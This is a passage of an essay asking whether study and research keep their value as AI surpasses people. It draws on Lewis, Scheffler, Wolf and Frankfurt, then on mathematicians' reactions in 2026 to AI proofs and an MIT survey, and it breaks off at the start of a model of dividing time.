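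Reading widely has some indirect support. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent wrote five papers on questions it had set itself, and changing the one- or two-sentence description of the research area changed the kind of research it did. Someone who has read enough to suggest an unusual direction could therefore influence the research greatly with very little effort. Sohl-Dickstein also expected new ways of framing a question to outlast most other research. But an unusual direction may be a bad one, and the agent's experiments didn't test whether widely read people choose better directions.

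One advantage of practice is that people can find out when they are wrong. Practising with someone else may also help. Some of the disagreements in TASTE arose because one researcher had misread a proposal, and discussion revealed the mistake. Skill with a particular model may soon be out of date, but the flaw in Fable 5's repeated runs would be a flaw in any field and with any model.

The planner could spend her first twenty hours learning how chance and selective reporting can mislead, and then practise on her city's bus routes. Before the city changes a route, she and the AI could each predict how many passengers it will gain or lose, and she could compare both predictions with the counts a month after the change. If the AI's predictions are consistently closer after a year, she no longer needs statistics to direct it and can drop the course unless she enjoys it.

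## Whether a pursuit keeps its worth when the world is about to change

The transport planner may want to finish her statistics course even if she no longer needs it, because she likes understanding how averages can mislead. Many people give a reason like hers for reading history or doing mathematics, and some of them conclude that AI timelines have no bearing on it. They argue roughly as follows:

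1. Understanding has final value.
2. Final value does not depend on what comes later.
3. So a pursuit that brings understanding is worth as much with three years left as with thirty.

The first premise is more plausible for some subjects than for others. Lederman suggests that understanding how penicillin works may matter mainly because of what it allowed people to do, whereas understanding mathematics or the nature of our existence could well be good in itself. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion needs a small correction. If the nurse learning Greek never reaches Homer, she will have gotten less from the whole pursuit than she hoped. At most, what she does understand along the way is worth as much as it would have been with thirty years left.

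### Lewis on studying in wartime

C. S. Lewis, who didn't accept the first premise as it stands, gave a well-known defence of studying in a crisis in *Learning in War-Time* (1939), a sermon to Oxford students at the start of the Second World War. He asked on their behalf what use it was to begin a task they had so little chance of finishing. He also asked how, even if they had time to finish, they could care about it while their friends' lives and the freedom of Europe were at stake.

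Lewis, a literary scholar who had fought in the previous war, began with a harder problem, which Christian students already faced in peacetime. They believed that everyone was on the way to heaven or hell, so they had to explain why anyone should spend part of a short life on mathematics or biology. Lewis argued that if learning is justified despite that objection, it is also justified during a European war. This step needs his religious premises, because a reader who doesn't believe in hell has nothing that makes the war look small by comparison.

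Lewis claimed that war creates no absolutely new situation, because people have always lived on the edge of a precipice. Even the nineteenth century looks calm only from a distance. There was always a good reason to put off learning until a danger had passed or an injustice had been put right, and if people had waited until they were secure, they would never have begun. Instead they proved theorems in besieged cities and argued about metaphysics in condemned cells.

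Lewis didn't think this history settled the matter. He believed human nature was fallen, so the fact that people behave a certain way didn't prove that they should. Readers who don't believe in the Fall have reason to be just as cautious, since people have also started wars in every century.

He then argued that people can't really suspend their intellectual lives. He had expected life in the trenches to be all war, but found that soldiers talked less about the campaign the closer they were to the front line. In his view, people who give up good books and rational thought will read bad books and think irrationally instead. This psychological claim is fairly believable. If the bookkeeper gave up medieval history for the sake of AI, she might well spend her evenings scrolling through AI news.

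Lewis also thought there was a limit to what people owe in an emergency. People have a duty to rescue a drowning man, perhaps even if they die doing it, and those who live on a dangerous coast may have a duty to learn life-saving. But someone who talked about nothing else, and wanted all other activity to stop until everyone could swim, would be a monomaniac. Lewis called such a duty "worth dying for, but not worth living for", and he put military and political duties in the same class. The reason he gave was religious, that only God can claim the whole of a person, but an atheist would find someone so fixated on life-saving just as unbalanced.

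Lewis's account of why knowledge is worth having depends almost entirely on God. He called it a dangerous error to think that the work of scholars and poets is meritorious in itself. He thought that Beethoven's work, like a cleaner's, becomes spiritual only if it is offered to God. In his view, people may pursue knowledge for its own sake, in a sense, because God gave them the appetite for it and gives no appetite in vain. Without God, the appetite alone doesn't show that knowledge is worth pursuing, since people also have an appetite for gossip. Anyone who wants Lewis's conclusion without his theology needs another argument that understanding is valuable for its own sake.

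He told the students that upbringing, talents and circumstances are usually a tolerable guide to a person's vocation, so if their parents had sent them to Oxford and their country let them stay, they probably ought to study. A more modest, secular version is that people should do what they are well placed to do, which might mean that an astronomer with the right skills should move into AI. He also gave some practical reasons for study. Somebody has to answer bad philosophy, and a person who knows the past is less easily taken in by present fashions. These reasons don't depend much on religion, but they justify learning by its effects.

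Finally, Lewis warned the students against excitement, frustration and fear. Excitement makes scholars think about the war when they meant to think about their work. He said there is always some distraction, such as a love affair, an illness or a lost job, and that the people who achieve much want knowledge badly enough to seek it in bad conditions. This is also good advice for people who keep interrupting their work to check for new AI models.

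He used "frustration" to mean the feeling that there won't be time to finish. He replied that nobody finishes, because even the longest life leaves a scholar a beginner. He advised the students to leave the future in God's hands and hold their long-term plans lightly. An atheist can also hold long-term plans lightly, though with less comfort than someone who trusts God with the future.

He answered the fear of war by observing that everyone dies, so war can't make death more common. It makes some deaths come earlier and forces people to remember that death comes to everyone.

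Most of this applies to AI as a source of danger or distraction, but much less to AI that can do the intellectual work itself. A student who came back from the war could resume studying the sound laws of Anglo-Saxon where he had left off, but a student who comes back to a problem in 2030 may find that AI has solved it. In that respect the situation is new. Lewis's point about waiting also assumes that one emergency will always follow another. If people knew that the world would settle down in three years, they could put some studies off until then without waiting indefinitely. But they don't know that, and forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later.

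His answer to fear also has a gap. Every student in the church would die someday, but they could expect other people to go on living, reading and teaching. Some people who worry about AI doubt even that.

### If humanity had no future

In *The Afterlife*, two lectures later published in *Death and the Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler (2012) asked how much that expectation matters. By "the afterlife" he means the lives of other people after one's own death. Suppose you knew that you would live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid would destroy the earth thirty days after you died. Would you go on with what you are doing now?

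Scheffler thinks a cancer researcher might well stop her research. A cure could be decades away, and even if she found one tomorrow, people would benefit from it only briefly. He is less sure about historians, anthropologists and theoretical physicists. Their work often has no practical aim, but they usually have readers in mind, and those readers would soon be gone.

Scheffler adds a second scenario to address the possibility that people would be horrified by the asteroid only because it would kill their friends and children. It comes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than twenty-five years, but everyone alive can still reach old age. An Oxford don tries to enjoy books, music, food and wine, but hardly ever succeeds. In case the last generation is only worried about who will look after it, Scheffler imagines robots that would do so. He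 still finds it incredible that people would face the end of humanity as calmly as they now face their own deaths.

From these cases he draws the "afterlife conjecture", that if people knew humanity was about to die out, they would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to take part in them and stop caring about them. He suggests that this may be because people think of a good human life as one link in a long chain of generations. This explanation would apply even to private study. If there were no later generations, someone who tried to understand quantum mechanics might not find it as rewarding as people do now.

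The conjecture is about how people would feel, and those feelings could be mistaken. Scheffler separates it from the claim that their activities really would be worth less, which he finds convincing for cancer research. He is torn about intellectual work. If a historian lost heart in his research on Bulgarian military history, he might be making a mistake, or he might have discovered that its value had always depended on its place in a continuing human history.

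If the historian has made a discovery, the second premise is false for his work. The premise isn't true by definition either, because how good something is for its own sake can depend on its relation to other things. Keeping a tradition alive, for example, could be good for its own sake, but nobody can do it if the tradition is about to end.

### Wolf's and Frankfurt's replies

The book also includes a reply by the philosopher Susan Wolf. According to a reader's notes in *Comments to Death and the Afterlife* (2014), she thinks artists and scholars would probably carry on, since many of them hope only to make a small contribution to their own generation. She agrees with Scheffler that people wouldn't be happy, but thinks their lives could still have meaning, partly because they could comfort and care for one another.

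Wolf also asks how people ought to react, using an example of Scheffler's. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The joke works because the end is billions of years away. Scheffler thinks Alvy might have a point if the end were due soon after his own death. He suggests that people ignore the distant end mainly because they don't know how to think about such lengths of time.

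Wolf reasons in the opposite direction. According to the review of *Death and the Afterlife* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks Alvy has time and reason to do his homework, and that people facing a much nearer end would be badly shaken at first but should eventually "snap out of it". They could still create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other. An essay in the magazine The Point similarly argues that, because there will certainly be a last generation some day, Scheffler "had better be wrong" if anybody's life then is to be worth living.

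The comparison with Alvy works better for some pursuits than for others. If the universe has ten years left rather than billions, a boy who studies physics in order to build power stations may have no time to build them, but a boy who wants to know why the universe is expanding can still find out.

Harry Frankfurt defends a larger class of activities, arguing that whatever people value for its own sake, including music and friendship, would keep its importance. He thinks painting a marvellous picture could satisfy the painter even if nobody would be left to see it after doomsday, and that even the search for a cure might be worth continuing for the activity itself. Losing the future benefits could help people notice what they value for its own sake. He also suspects that people need others to be aware of them, but that people alive now could meet this need just as well.

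Altshuler, in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, objects that valuing philosophy is different from valuing the production of more of it. He imagines Frankfurt alone on an island with a quill and a scroll, knowing that the sea will cover the island soon after his death, and asks whether Frankfurt would still write a reply to Scheffler. Altshuler suspects that most people in that position would find the problem as interesting as ever but write nothing about it. Frankfurt could answer that he has no contemporaries on the island, which is a different loss from having no posterity. Altshuler's distinction still matters here, because reading philosophy depends much less on the future than writing it does.

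In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman describes a case where the future seems to make no difference to a project's worth. Alice is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, and the organisers have banned photographs. Halfway through, she learns that humanity has become infertile. Timmerman thinks she would be mistaken to value the sculpture less, because the same guests will admire it just as much. He admits that reasonable people disagree. An evening with a good book is more like Alice's sculpture than like cancer research, because nearly all of its benefits come that same evening.

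The table summarises what the three philosophers expect to survive if humanity has no future.

| Pursuit | Scheffler | Wolf | Frankfurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research towards a distant cure | Loses most of its point | People would have to reconsider it | Might still be worth doing as an activity |
| Scholarship written for readers | Undecided | Would probably continue | Survives as far as people value it for its own sake |
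| Painting, novels and music | In danger, because future audiences disappear | Would probably continue | Survives |
| Learning and reading for oneself | Might become less rewarding | Still worthwhile, since people can gain wisdom | Survives |

Nobody has tested any of this, and doing so would be difficult. The scenarios also assume that the end is certain. Someone who gives AI a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone still thinks humanity will probably have a future, and Scheffler's conjecture is about people who have lost confidence that it will. The conjecture may fit the few who think extinction is almost inevitable, but they could take Wolf's side without changing their forecast.

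In a footnote, Scheffler also considers a case in which humanity disappears but a new species of nonhuman persons takes its place. He thinks this might be some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history was connected with ours, but doubts that it would seem as good as our own survival. A mathematician who expected machines to outlive us and go on proving theorems would have to decide whether the machines counted as successors.

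### If people live on and AI does everything better

Extinction would take away the people a project was meant to benefit. If people live on while AI does the intellectual work, they still get the benefit, but from AI. A cancer researcher would lose her project because AI had cured the disease, and she could hardly wish it otherwise. An author would still have an audience, although readers might prefer AI's books. Altshuler (2020) observes in *The Significance of Future Generations* that people who stick with a hobby such as brewing tend to start caring whether others will carry it on. In this future others could, and traditions could last for centuries. Few of Scheffler's worries would remain, but people would have to find reasons to do things that nobody needed them to do.

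Lederman explains that the philosopher Bernard Suits argued in the 1970s that people in a world without needed work could find purpose in "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Suits called these attempts games. They include chess and bridge, but also running a marathon or skiing to the South Pole when planes can fly there. A crossword also fits the description, because the solver could wait for the newspaper to print the answers the next day.

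John Danaher, an Irish lawyer and philosopher, builds on this idea in *Automation and Utopia*. He thinks most work is bad for most people most of the time, and wants society to eliminate its need for human workers sooner. Challenges that people choose for themselves would then give them some of the purpose they now get from their jobs.

Suppose a librarian who once studied mathematics spends her Sunday mornings working through a proof that AI found last spring. AI can tell her in a second that the theorem is true, but to see why, she has to follow the argument until it makes sense to her, and nobody can do that for her. Suits's phrase about unnecessary obstacles doesn't really fit what she is doing, because she can't understand the proof without working through its difficulty. If understanding is good for its own sake, she gains the same thing she would have gained from a proof by a person.

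She could also put the proof in a drawer and try to find one herself. She would then be playing a game in Suits's sense, because she would be refusing help that would save her months. She might come to understand the theorem better, or she might fail and have to read the proof. Either way, she must value the attempt as well as the understanding, since reading the proof would be much quicker.

Scheffler's worry about games applies to the second plan. A player may care a great deal about putting a hotel on a Monopoly square, then not at all once the game is over. He thinks people may enjoy this temporary concern as a relief from the burden of things that really matter. If hardly anything else mattered, people would have less to get relief from, and games might lose their charm. He adds that people might instead turn to games as a substitute.

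Lederman points out that chess has never been more popular, more than twenty years after a computer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. That is good evidence that people can enjoy a game when machines play it better, but much weaker evidence that games could give purpose to a whole life, because today's chess players also have jobs, families and other people who need them. People also vary a lot. Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to DeepMind's program, retired because even the best human player could not defeat AI. A retired man who commented on Lederman's essay said he had spent four years on films, video games and books without looking for meaning in them, and was happy.

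The librarian has an advantage over the Monopoly player, however she approaches the theorem, because she still knows why it is true when she stops studying. Study can be as voluntary as a game and still leave the student with something that matters outside the activity.

Nick Bostrom raises a harder problem in *Deep Utopia*, where he imagines a robot that could bring up a child with more skill and patience than any parent. He suggests that if you would sometimes snap at your daughter and the robot never would, it would be selfish to insist on raising her yourself. Lederman isn't sure this follows, because much of what people do for each other meets small needs, and the good of helping might outweigh the harm of doing it less well.

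Bostrom's argument could easily apply to teaching. Suppose the librarian wants to explain the proof to her nephew, and AI would explain it better. If he only wants to understand it, she should probably let AI explain it, but he may also want to spend the morning with her. This objection doesn't apply to her own study, because learning slowly takes nothing from anyone else.

She could still be shut out if the proofs became too hard. Lederman fears that a superintelligence's work would be as incomprehensible to people as human work is to cockroaches, and that people would then no longer feel part of a shared effort to advance knowledge. An amateur like the librarian might not lose much, because she could spend the rest of her life on mathematics that people already understood by 2020 and never reach the end of it.

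A professional would lose more. Lederman says that he was trained to produce knowledge, not just acquire it, and takes little personal comfort from a future in which people learn what machines have found. Lewis might have seen a temptation here, since he warned the students that scholars can come to love their own knowing more than the thing known, or to love the reputation it brings. But a wish to contribute isn't always vanity, because other people may need the contribution.

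Even if AI had thought of all the philosophical arguments, Lederman notes, people would still have to weigh them for themselves and make up their minds. That thinking would be neither a game nor a way of catching up with machines. A woman who asks whether she owes anything to her dead parents doesn't have her own answer until she has considered the reasons.

### Worth and hours

The argument from final value therefore succeeds for a fairly large class of pursuits. It works for reading, learning and thinking things through, provided understanding is good for its own sake and Scheffler is wrong about how far private study depends on posterity. If people live on, only the first condition has to hold. The argument doesn't support trying to be first, and it covers only part of what a professional researcher does.

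A pursuit can keep its worth and still deserve fewer hours, though many people who accept that its worth is unchanged conclude that their hours should be too. Suppose a scholar is reading beside a river when a man falls in and shouts for help. The page is as interesting as it was a minute earlier, but the scholar should put the book down because doing something else is now worth more. The retired teacher whose daughter needed help was in the same position.

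The alternatives to a pursuit can also get worse. A payroll clerk who studies in the evenings for a professional qualification may decide that AI will do the job before she can recover the fees. If she drops the course, she might spend twice as much time on astronomy, even though it is worth no more to her than before. Timmerman argues, in a related point about doomsday, that people who lose one meaningful project could make up for it with others of comparable worth. Someone who believes that about their own life has less reason to hold on to their current pursuit.

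Final value offers an answer to the doctoral student's question to Bessis about whether all that research was for nothing. The understanding the student gained was worth having, whatever AI does next. But the student could fully accept this and still not know whether to spend the next year on the thesis, because that depends on what else they could do with the year.

A defender's best reply is that people shouldn't weigh some of their pursuits against the alternatives hour by hour. Scheffler's account of valuing helps explain why. On his view, valuing something is more than a momentary preference, because it gives people reasons that extend over time and makes them glad or sorry depending on how the thing fares. He thinks our commitment to keeping our values is part of what makes them ours, even though they may still change, and that this commitment steadies our lives from day to day.

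Suppose a man has read Dante with the same three friends every Thursday for twenty years. If he asked each week whether he could do more good elsewhere that evening, the others could never count on him, and the group would probably break up. He would also be a worse friend, even in the weeks when he decided to come. Part of the value of these evenings depends on his not reconsidering them every week.

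This is a good reason not to reconsider a commitment every time a new AI model comes out, but people can still change how they spend their time. Some habits aren't commitments. Someone who reads whatever is lying on the kitchen table lets nobody down by reading less. Commitments also have to allow for emergencies. Lewis told his students that study looked like their duty "at the moment", while their country let them remain at Oxford, and he accepted a duty to take part in the war.

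A commitment also doesn't usually fix the number of hours. The Dante group would survive if it met once a fortnight, though it might not survive meeting once a year, because everyone would forget where they had stopped reading. If a friend needs the man's help all spring with a campaign for an AI law, he could ask the group to meet monthly until the vote. He wouldn't have to persuade himself or the others that Dante had become less worth reading.

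## How mathematicians responded to AI in 2026

When Lederman asked how people would feel once machines made the discoveries, he had to rely on comparisons with polar explorers and chess players. Then, over a few months in 2026, AI took over much of mathematicians' research. Their reactions are the best evidence so far of what had motivated people in an intellectual field.

### The results

In February eleven mathematicians challenged AI developers with ten problems that they had solved themselves but not yet published. Google DeepMind's system Aletheia solved six. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Jeremy Avigad (2026), who directs an American institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics, admitted he was surprised and concluded that AI would soon prove theorems better than people can.

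In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Noga Alon had called it "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. In July Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, and OpenAI soon announced solutions to ten more major problems. Mathematicians usually discuss a result in seminars and send it to a journal, but that summer Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced one in a social media post consisting entirely of about 24,000 plus and minus signs, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

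A solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing fluids, appeared in September. The 372 results, which included the conjecture Dana Moshkovitz had been working towards, followed in October. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. A month earlier the Fields medallist Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would prove it together in about 2050.

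The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes four checks, all of which finished without errors by the next day. The volunteers who maintain Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

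Hardly anyone could yet explain why the hypothesis was true. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, began a guide in ordinary mathematical language, which he was writing with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November it had reached 265 pages and still depended on thirteen statements it didn't prove.

### A survey of young mathematicians

Three graduate students at MIT, Anna Brandenberger, Hanna Mularczyk and Dora Woodruff, asked early-career mathematicians how they were responding to AI. They had planned to survey only their own department, so that they could write to it about the problems AI was causing. But the questionnaire spread, and 268 people at nearly 60 institutions answered it anonymously, according to *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

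The respondents replied between 17 September and 8 October, well before the Riemann proof. About 85 per cent were graduate students and the rest were postdoctoral researchers, according to a Chinese blog on population research, 严肃的人口学八卦 (2026), in *《模型一代》一文爆火，为什么年轻人是受AI冲击影响最大的人群*. Most were in the United States. The three students published the results on 29 October as *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*.

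*AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports mathematicians' answers to several questions, including whether they had become more or less likely to stay in academic mathematics "over the last couple of months".

| Subject | Unfavourable answer | Favourable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in academic mathematics | 70% less likely | 9% more likely |
| Motivation for research | 77% less motivated | 10% more motivated |
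| Getting a tenured job | 76% expect it to be harder | 7% expect it to be easier |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

Many of the mathematicians surveyed used AI anyway. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* reports that, of those who described their uses, 85 per cent searched the literature with it and 54 per cent had it prove particular results. About 17 per cent of the respondents paid $200 a month for the most expensive version of ChatGPT, often from a student stipend and mostly because they feared falling behind.

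Some had also become secretive, and avoided discussing unfinished work at conferences or left the future research section out of their papers. One described a visitor who heard about a problem that a research group had been stuck on for months and agreed to work on it with them without AI. A few days later, the visitor emailed the head of the group a complete proof by AI.

### Fear for jobs and loss of interest

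Someone might plan to leave mathematics because they expect no job or because the work no longer seems worth doing, and the table can't separate these reasons. If everyone answered both questions, at least 53 per cent said both that tenure would be harder to get and that they felt less motivated, and either could have caused the other. Students who expect no post after five years have less reason to care about the thesis, while losing interest will probably make the thesis worse and a post harder to get.

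Another question came closer to measuring interest alone. Some senior mathematicians have suggested that AI could find the proofs while people did the "proof digestion", which means working out what the proofs show, putting them in textbooks and explaining them to colleagues. More than half the respondents told the students they would rather leave the field if this were the only work left. This suggests that many of them want something from mathematics beyond a salary and a supply of interesting proofs.

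But some of them may have rejected the job because they didn't believe it would exist. Respondents asked who would pay large numbers of young researchers to explain proofs that machines had already found, and they expected AI to take over the explaining too. Rubinstein used AI for his guide, which suggests they have a point.

Eighty-six respondents said they would be very unhappy if AI solved a problem they were working on, and six said they would be very happy. This suggests that many wanted to find the answer themselves, since anyone who wanted only the answer should be pleased to get it early. They may also have been worried about their careers, because a graduate student needs solved problems for papers and job applications. One respondent said that several papers their collaborators were writing had become unpublishable after AI companies' announcements this year.

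People with secure jobs are a useful comparison. Charles Fefferman, who is 77, is hopeful because AI can quickly try out ideas whose small chance of success once didn't justify the work. Baker, in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, reports being angry and in mourning as well as excited. He uses AI to prove theorems and to understand ideas that interest him, and would be thrilled if progress could stop where it is. His colleague Josephine Yu is simply sad. She says that when she reads a paper she marvels at the people who thought of the ideas, and that AI's mathematics doesn't give her the same awe or joy. She compares it to an album of AI-generated songs by her favourite band, which she wouldn't buy.

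A secure job probably removes some of the distress, but not all of it. Asking tenured professors the same questions would show roughly how much, but nobody seems to have done so.

### How far to trust the figures

The three students warn that the people who chose to answer don't represent the whole profession. The questionnaire began as preparation for a letter of complaint, so it probably attracted people who were already dissatisfied. If 1,000 people saw it and none of those who ignored it had become less likely to stay, the share who had would fall from 70 per cent to 19 per cent. That assumption is extreme, and 19 per cent would still be a lot, but the result depends heavily on the people who didn't reply.

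The main question also asked only whether the probability of staying had gone up or down, so a drop from 95 per cent to 90 counted the same as a drop from 60 per cent to 10. In all, 81 per cent had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8 per cent had decided to. The survey also followed a summer of startling announcements, and people's feelings may settle.

Interviews from the summer were more optimistic. A reporter for Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia, from famous professors to incoming graduate students, and was surprised how many were optimistic. The International Congress of Mathematicians met there in July, before some of the largest results. These interviews can't show how common optimism was, but they suggest that the survey results partly reflect who answered and when.

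There is little evidence yet of how mathematicians have responded. *AI in mathematics 2026* (2026) mentions a Fields medallist who left academia for OpenAI on the day of the award, but the medallist moved into AI, and few graduate students have such an offer. Applications to doctoral programmes over the next two winters will be better evidence.

### Letters and proposals

In September, more than 20 Fields medallists, including Tao and Peter Scholze, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a statement warning technology companies against treating open problems merely as tests for their models. More than 7,200 mathematicians signed it within days. Tao has explained the objection elsewhere, in a passage Baker quotes. Mathematicians set problems mostly because trying to solve them leads people to develop new mathematics, and they seldom badly need the answer. If AI supplies the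 answer too early, and the company doesn't reveal how the AI found it, mathematics as a whole could end up worse off.

The same month, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society signed a letter that was mainly about a danger to everyone rather than a loss to mathematics. They asked the society's president to declare an AI "emergency" and expressed "extreme concern" about what the pace of development meant for humanity and civilisation. They had watched models go in three months from the level of a strong student to solving problems at the frontier of research. *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports that another 500 mathematicians endorsed the letter and that about a thousand people, most of them online, attended a meeting the society held in October.

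Mathematicians are good judges of how fast AI has improved at mathematics, but this doesn't make them experts on whether AI will kill people. Signing a letter also takes so little time that none of the signatories had to give up any mathematics to do it.

Proposals for the profession have to address who will pay. Avigad thinks academic mathematicians have jobs largely because students enjoy the subject and because engineers and economists need courses in it. AI threatens both. Colleagues often remind him that professional chess players still exist, but this gives him little comfort, since schools don't make children play chess for thirteen years and few people can earn a living teaching it. If enjoyment is the best argument for teaching mathematics, he writes, "we are in for a rough time". He wants mathematicians to "own" AI by adapting it to their purposes and teaching students to use it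 wisely.

In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue that the profession should stop rewarding people for being first. They describe an "ownership culture" in which mathematicians compete for priority and build careers on lists of publications. They propose that committees instead use talks, oral examinations and long conversations to judge how deeply people understand mathematics and how well they choose questions and explain ideas. In a shorter version with the same title, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) add that a doctoral thesis "need not contain the first proof of anything".

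Hiring by conversation would pay people for what most of the survey's respondents say attracted them to mathematics. When the students asked respondents why they had chosen the field, the most common answers were understanding it deeply and creating or appreciating beauty, with solving problems third. But hiring this way takes far more of a committee's time than counting papers, and it may favour confident talkers and people the committee already knows. It also doesn't create any jobs. Etingof and Gerovitch compare mathematicians to a fire department, which a town has to maintain between fires, because expertise takes years to build and fades without practice. But while a town can count its fires, nobody knows how often society would need people who understood mathematics that AI already understood, so the comparison would justify keeping some mathematicians without showing how many.

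One survey respondent compared the $40,000 a university might pay a postdoctoral researcher for a year with $2,000 for AI that a professor could use instead. In October, the Simons Foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic announced $15 million for running workshops, checking AI's results and setting standards. A commenter on Tao's blog calculated that this would pay for only a few dozen two-year postdoctoral posts.

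Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* offers reassurance from history. Mathematicians haven't always made their living by proving theorems for universities. Archimedes advised a king, Fermat practised law, and sixteenth-century Italians won posts in equation-solving duels, so they had reason to keep their methods secret. Euclid is famous mainly for organising what people already knew. These examples show that mathematics can survive a change in who pays for it, but they don't help students who need jobs soon. The essay also rejects a proposal by a mathematician named Weinreich that departments reserve jobs for people who avoid AI, arguing that anyone who cares about the uses of mathematics can't ignore what AI discovers. But it defends curiosity as good in itself and describes the pleasure of exploring the unknown with only thought and a blank sheet of paper, an experience AI has already changed.

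### Thurston's aim

Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026) recorded a discussion at the July congress about what mathematicians value in doing mathematics. William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, had already given an answer that many of them now repeat: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy* opens with this line. Collas (2026) explains in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding rather than starting from how they prove theorems.

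If Thurston was right that the aim of mathematics is human understanding, 17 million lines of Lean that nobody can follow are only the beginning of the work. AI would have left mathematicians with more to do than ever, and of the kind that matters most. Most of the survey's respondents agree with that aim, yet more than half would leave the profession if it became devoted to understanding what AI had proved. One explained why by comparing an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. People can cross it safely, the respondent said, but those who have never touched the rock in the valley won't know why the bridge has to be there.

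This could mean that people understand a proof properly only if they have struggled with the problem first. That seems partly true, but it would also apply to proofs by other people, and mathematicians have always learned from proofs they didn't find themselves. A student can still struggle with a problem for a week before reading the AI's answer. If the respondent wanted only the understanding that comes from this struggle, AI has taken very little away.

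Baker has a more convincing explanation. He thinks that what many mathematicians value is the sense of illumination that comes from proving something new, and belonging to a community that has done this for thousands of years. Until 2026, they didn't have to ask which part they wanted, because proving a theorem gave them illumination, novelty and community, and often a job as well. AI has made it possible to have some of these without the others, and mathematicians are finding out which ones they miss.

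The separation could already happen in small ways. Bessis says his best theorem is one he never wrote down. He thought of it while preparing his last invited conference talk, after leaving academia to found a company, and added it as a remark at the bottom of the last slide. He apparently treasures the illumination, though he shared only the remark with other mathematicians.

Avigad also describes a team, led mostly by young researchers, that spent nearly two years preparing a Lean version of Maryna Viazovska's proof about packing spheres in eight dimensions. A company called Math Inc. contributed for a while, then stopped communicating with the team and used its AI to finish the work. Nobody had doubted Viazovska's proof, so Avigad considers the finished code close to worthless on its own. The team had wanted to understand her argument better and build tools that others could use, and its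 leaders feared that nobody would bother to do this once the company declared the work done. They could still study the proof, and the company agreed to help them improve the code, but they had lost a reason to work on it together.

Yu also grieves for the company she finds in mathematics, which feels to her like a conversation with people who lived centuries ago. She fears that this conversation will now be mostly between machines. Another mathematician, Aougab (2026), says in *Navigating the AI crisis* that mathematics is by definition a human practice. That may be a good reason to keep paying people to do it, but a student who has lost interest won't regain it by hearing that what Claude did wasn't really mathematics.

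The loss therefore seems real, and larger than Thurston's aim would suggest. It falls mainly on people who, like Moshkovitz, wanted to contribute something new. Those who wanted to understand mathematics have lost much less, and some have gained. Baker now uses AI to learn mathematics that interests him, which he calls the ostensible purpose of research.

### History, philosophy and amateur study

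Romero calls the survey "a prognosis for everything else", but mathematics was more exposed to AI than most fields. Companies can score AI's attempts at a proof because a computer can check them overnight, whereas no program can check whether a historian has understood the causes of the First World War. Anyone can also usually read a mathematical problem and try to solve it, but a historian's evidence may be in a box that nobody has opened.

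Being first also matters more in mathematics than in history or philosophy. Once somebody has proved a theorem, a second proof is worth much less, and the German mathematician Moritz Kassmann says that until the end of August this year, being first to a theorem was central to hiring and promotion. Two historians can both write good books about the same war. Philosophers would still have to weigh AI's arguments for themselves, as Lederman noted, and could write replies. People in these fields may therefore lose less than mathematicians, even if AI becomes as good at their subjects as it is at mathematics. The exception is work where they hope to be first, such as finding a lost letter or dating a manuscript.

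Many respondents worried about a shortage of problems for beginners, because young mathematicians develop judgement by solving small problems that AI can now solve immediately. Some doctoral students said that when they brought questions to their supervisors, they were told to ask AI. Historians learn in a similar way, by transcribing dull documents and writing a first article that few people read. If supervisors give that work to AI, students could lose their training long before AI can write good history.

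People can also become discouraged before AI can do their work. An essay by a humanities student at Tsinghua University in Beijing spread widely in November because it expressed a fear that many young people shared. The blog 严肃的人口学八卦 contrasts humanities students, who mostly imagine losing their value, with mathematicians, who have seen AI do their work. The blog's survey found that the university students who used AI the most were also the most worried that it would replace them. They may understand AI better, or they may study subjects where it works well.

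Most of the survey is about problems that amateurs don't have. The librarian who works on proofs on Sundays has no tenure to win, no grant to lose and no reason to hide what she is working on. Baker expects people to keep doing mathematics after machines do it better, as they still play chess, which is easier to believe about her than about a professional who needs a salary. It is also easier for her than for young mathematicians looking for jobs to notice whether she minds when AI finds the answer first. She has lost almost nothing this year if she is delighted and wants to see how the answer works, but if she feels like giving up, then she had also been hoping to discover something herself.

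## How to divide time when the date is uncertain

Most of the young mathematicians who answered the MIT survey had considered changing their plans because of AI, but few had decided to. The rest might find it easier to decide if they knew when AI would overtake the work they hoped to do. Nobody can tell them, so they have to choose how to spend their time without knowing. A simple model can at least show how much the date matters to a particular choice, and sometimes it matters very little.

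### A simple model

An hour of study is worth roughly

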